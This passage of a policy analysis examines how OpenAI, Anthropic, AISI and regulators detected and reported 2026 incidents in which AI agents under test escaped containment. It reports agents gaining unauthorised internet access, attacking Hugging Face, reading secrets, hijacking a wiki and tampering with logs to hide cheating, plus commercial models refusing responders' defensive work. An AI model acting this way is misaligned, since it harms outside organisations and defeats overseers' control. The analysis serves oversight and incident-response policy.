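| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 to 19 July | Hugging Face, about 13 July | Law enforcement, by 16 July; European Commission, before 21 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, with outside firms |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 23 to 24 July | European Commission, before 30 July | Anthropic and its testing contractor |
| Meta and one company | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
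| AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI, 28 July | AISI is a public body | AISI |

Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, probably within two days of the break-in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company said it had shut the attacker out and told law enforcement agencies, but did not know which model was behind the attack. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted the company about the cause. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.

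OpenAI took longer, although its agents had caused trouble before. In late May an internal team saw agents getting internet access they should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that somebody had taken over part of its research system. It repaired the system and resumed testing two days later. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI worked out the next day that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it told the public on 21 July.

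OpenAI (2026) wrote in that first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is accurate about the alert of 19 July, but it omits that Hugging Face had described the attack publicly three days earlier, and that OpenAI made the connection only after comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face's records. Reuters put the companies' first contact at about 20 July, while OpenAI says it wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Both can be right, since the 17 July message was not about the cause of the attack.

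No American agency has published an account that could be used to check OpenAI's. In Europe, senior Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. Benifei's complaint that Europe learned of the breach from a blog is therefore wrong about the Commission, though it may be true of the Parliament. The Commission can hardly have had more than a day's notice, because OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and published on 21 July.

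Anthropic started looking for incidents only because of OpenAI's announcement. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next day. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. Two of them had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings. The earliest incidents, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months.

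AISI responded fastest once an alert came. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI did not tell OpenAI, whose model was responsible for two of the 19 actions, until 3 August, six days later (OpenAI, 2026). The two accounts otherwise agree on the dates, the hour and the number of actions.

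### Whether more public staff would have changed the result

More staff at CISA or CAISI would have made no difference before 8 July, because no public body is known to have heard about OpenAI's warnings and no federal rule required the company to report them.

A reporting rule might have helped, depending on its deadline. The table applies three deadlines to three moments in OpenAI's timeline: 72 hours under New York's law, five days under the EU's code of practice for cybersecurity breaches, and 15 days under California's law. This is based on the generous assumption that each moment would have triggered the duty to report.

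| What OpenAI learned | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: an alert led back to agents under test | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: somebody had taken over part of the research system | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The break-in began on 11 July. Under the shorter deadlines, a report prompted by the June alert could have reached officials more than a week before it, and one prompted by the discovery on 5 July would have left them one to three days. The 15-day deadline would have been too late in every case.

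The June row is also the least realistic. OpenAI's on-call staff did not think the alert was serious enough to stop the test, so they were unlikely to have reported it to a government. Only a duty to report near-misses would have covered it, and such a duty would also bring in many reports of trivial events. An official reading the report would then have had to notice what OpenAI's staff had missed. That would have taken an experienced model evaluator, and the government has few.

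Public staff had a better chance in the week after the attack. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and an outside account that the agents had used. If an FBI or CISA analyst had read those records on 16 July and recognised the name, a phone call to OpenAI could have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents got much further into OpenAI's own systems. The call would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attacker had already gone. OpenAI didn't say when Hugging Face first saw the server name, so the clue may have come too late, and an outsider may not have recognised it.

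On 19 July, how quickly OpenAI's own staff responded mattered. The alert came at 12:03, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A response as fast as AISI's would have come before the agents read the secrets. AISI had an easier decision, because its staff quickly found an agent submitting malicious code to a real project, while OpenAI's alert was about unusual requests within its own network.

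AISI had the records and legal power it needed to respond to its incident. It owned the test systems, held all the logs and could switch the machines off without anyone's permission. It also has more than 100 technical staff. Even so, agents had been active since 25 July, and AISI found them through general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch the tests as they ran. It had also chosen to leave the agents' internet access open, and wrote that it had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. Twenty more evaluators might have built the monitoring sooner, but only if somebody had decided it was needed.

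Weekends may have caused some of the delay. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and the attack on Hugging Face and AISI's test both started on a Saturday. AISI noticed the problem on the Tuesday. Agents keep running at weekends, when most staff are off. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes five or six employees, if each works 36 hours a week for 44 weeks a year. A public team with twelve responders could therefore staff only two desks around the clock, with nobody left for investigations.

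### What an outsider could have checked

In the United States, the companies decided what outsiders saw. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore doesn't cover the warnings in May and June or the events of 19 July, which matter most for judging how well OpenAI responded.

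Anthropic's review is harder to check. Reading all 141,006 runs at ten minutes each would take about 23,500 hours, or a year's work for 15 analysts. Anthropic found the incidents in two days, so it must have used software for most of the search.

A public evaluator could not verify Anthropic's count of three incidents by reading a sample of the runs. The three incidents involved six runs. A random 1% sample, or 1,410 runs, would take one person about six and a half weeks to read and would have a 6% chance of including any of the six. To find out whether Anthropic had missed a fourth incident, a government would need all the runs, its own search tools and a few people who knew what to look for. Access comes first, but a government without such people could not use it. AISI has these skills and now plans to audit its own past tests.

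Hugging Face did similar work with a small team. It used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions and finished in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused its requests because their safeguards didn't distinguish responders from attackers, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A public response team could lose its first day to similar refusals if it had not chosen and tested a model beforehand.

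### How American officials reacted

An official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. A coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the administration for an independent investigation with outside auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. The administration has not announced one.

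The states went further. On 4 August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, asked OpenAI to preserve its records. State attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" and wanted it to halt such tests until it could show it had them under control. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, with 16 requests and a deadline of 14 September, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The subpoena rests on a state law against deceptive trade practices, which lawmakers did not write with AI agents in mind.

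So legal power did exist, though it was used a month after the disclosure, by an office that protects consumers. Among other things, the office requested the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about a model test. The answers may help a lawsuit, but explaining the agents' behaviour would take logs and people who can read them, and an attorney general's office probably has few such people.

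Members of Congress had less access to information. Representative Greg Casar sent OpenAI questions and asked for the logs. The company replied on 31 August by referring him to what it had already published. In a second letter, Casar called the response insufficient because it did not include the logs. A single House member can't compel a company to answer, and more technical staff in his office would not have changed that.

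A bill proposed by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would create something closer to an investigating body. It would add auditors accredited by the Commerce Department and a new post in the department to oversee AI security, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

Meanwhile the administration was finishing its voluntary framework for checking models before release. In early August it showed the final text to selected companies but did not let anyone photograph it, and the text included no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Congress has passed no law on what counts as an AI incident, who should investigate or how long they should take.

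Covino and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended changes that mostly concern notice and records. They would extend the voluntary framework to models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI model chiefly responsible for the incident. They would also standardize what an incident report must contain, who receives it and how soon. AI agents that deal with critical infrastructure would carry lasting identifiers to make attacks easier to trace. If OpenAI's agents had carried such identifiers, Hugging Face might have known whom to contact on 13 July.

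They also want agencies and infrastructure operators to have access to the best models for cyber defence, partly because Hugging Face had trouble with the commercial ones. They would train federal staff and give them secure computing for defensive research. These proposals would matter most once the reporting rules had brought in reports to work on.

### How European officials reacted

The EU had more power and used it fairly quickly. By 26 August, less than four weeks after the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October Henna Virkkunen said the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents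 they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

This is the clearest sign in any of the cases that a lack of legal power had been a limit. The companies had given the Commission some information, but the office wanted more, and in August it gained the power to demand it. Lack of staff did not stop it from asking, and reading the replies may not be a great burden either. If each of 30 companies sent 500 pages, and each reader got through 20 pages an hour, ten people could finish in about two weeks.

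Evaluating the models would take far longer. Testing one model from each company would occupy 33 people for a year, which is most of the AI safety unit, at the invented rate used earlier of eight people for six weeks per model. At most plausible rates, the office has enough people to demand documents from every company but to test the models of only a few.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Its duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model it never meant to release. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Critics told MLex (2026) that the office's powers may not be enough for models still in testing.

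The law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and two other OpenAI incidents show this uncertainty in practice. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly unnoticed. Outside researchers found the agents, and OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of another incident, "RubyGems", for which OpenAI had sent no formal report, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

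### Which rules bring reports in

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | By when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Begins January 2027 |
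| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice gives 5 or 15 days for different harms | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 15 days, less for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from December 2027 |
| CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for ransom payments | Rule unfinished |
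| "Notify Government" | Organisations training or testing AI agents | US government | No legal deadline | Voluntary |

SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which it defines mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. None of these happened in the summer's cases. The closest fit is a clause about models that deceive their developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to tamper with their logs to hide cheating. But the clause applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a company could reasonably decide that it had nothing to report.

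Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act calls high-risk, such as those used in medical devices or to sort job applicants. The EU has postponed the main duties for some of these systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The delay gives the national authorities, many of which did not exist in June, another year or more to hire staff to review the reports.

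CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers an incident. It might have required a report from Hugging Face, if the company was large enough to be covered, but not from OpenAI about what its agents had done to another organisation. The FBI already had Hugging Face's report. Officials lacked OpenAI's side of the incident, which was in its logs.

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October covers control incidents that harm nobody outside the company, so it would have fitted the events of May and June at OpenAI better than any of the laws. But a company can ignore its request to notify the government without breaking any rule. The two most forthcoming companies of the summer published long reports without being required to, while Meta released very little, so voluntary notification probably works best for companies that are already willing to disclose incidents.

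Short deadlines also have drawbacks, and in May the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) advised governments against timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. OpenAI was still learning what had happened a week after its announcement, when it reported that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. A report after 72 hours would have been incomplete, but it could still have been a useful warning if officials expected corrections.

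### Who would read the reports

Some of the offices that receive AI reports know far more about AI than others. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for fires, floods and earthquakes, and it does not seem to have said how many people will read reports from AI developers. New York's office is new. The AI Office's safety unit is the strongest team for the job, but its staff also have to study the replies to the August requests.

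None of them is likely to receive many reports from AI companies. Even counting the wiki and RubyGems, this summer's disclosures cover about ten separate incidents. A handful of people could handle that many reports, provided they could judge a company's explanation and knew whom to call. Each state that sets up its own office needs such people, although the reports will come from the same few companies. A team shared by California, New York and the federal government would need fewer of them than three separate offices.

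CISA has the opposite problem. In its proposed rule of April 2024, it estimated that CIRCIA would bring in about 210,500 reports from about 316,000 organisations by 2033. That averages roughly 26,000 a year over the eight years from 2026, or 500 a week. CISA triaged 30,000 incidents in 2025, and some of the new reports would cover incidents it already hears about.

CISA has not published how many analysts will read the reports. The next table shows how many it would need if each analyst works 36 hours a week for 44 weeks a year. The estimate is based on half an hour to read and sort each report, a day of follow-up for one in ten, and two weeks of work by two analysts for one in a hundred.

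| Work | Reports a year | Hours per report | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and sort | 26,000 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Follow up | 2,600 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Investigate | 260 | 144 | 24 |
| All of it | 26,000 | 2.7 on average | 44 |

On these assumptions, each of the 44 analysts would handle about 590 reports a year, or 13 per working week. With only 20 analysts, each would handle 1,300 a year, and the average time per report would fall from 2.7 hours to about 73 minutes. The agency would have to leave most of the serious cases alone or stop following up the others.

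More than half of the work comes from the 1% of reports that need an investigation. If 2% needed one, CISA would need 67 analysts instead of 44. So its estimate of total reports matters less for staffing than the share that need an investigation, which nobody can know until the reports arrive.

CISA might be able to supply 44 people. That is fewer than a fifth of the recruits it was preparing to hire in September, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). But the same recruits have to rebuild the teams that lost people in 2025, and they would still be learning the job when the first reports came in.

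Reports involving AI agents would be hard to spot among the rest. An analyst who sorts 72 reports a week has half an hour for each, and in that time would have to notice that an account of stolen credentials might describe an escaped agent instead of a criminal. Hugging Face had the complete records and a team that works on AI every day. It recognised that it was dealing with an AI agent, but could not tell whose it was until OpenAI got in touch.
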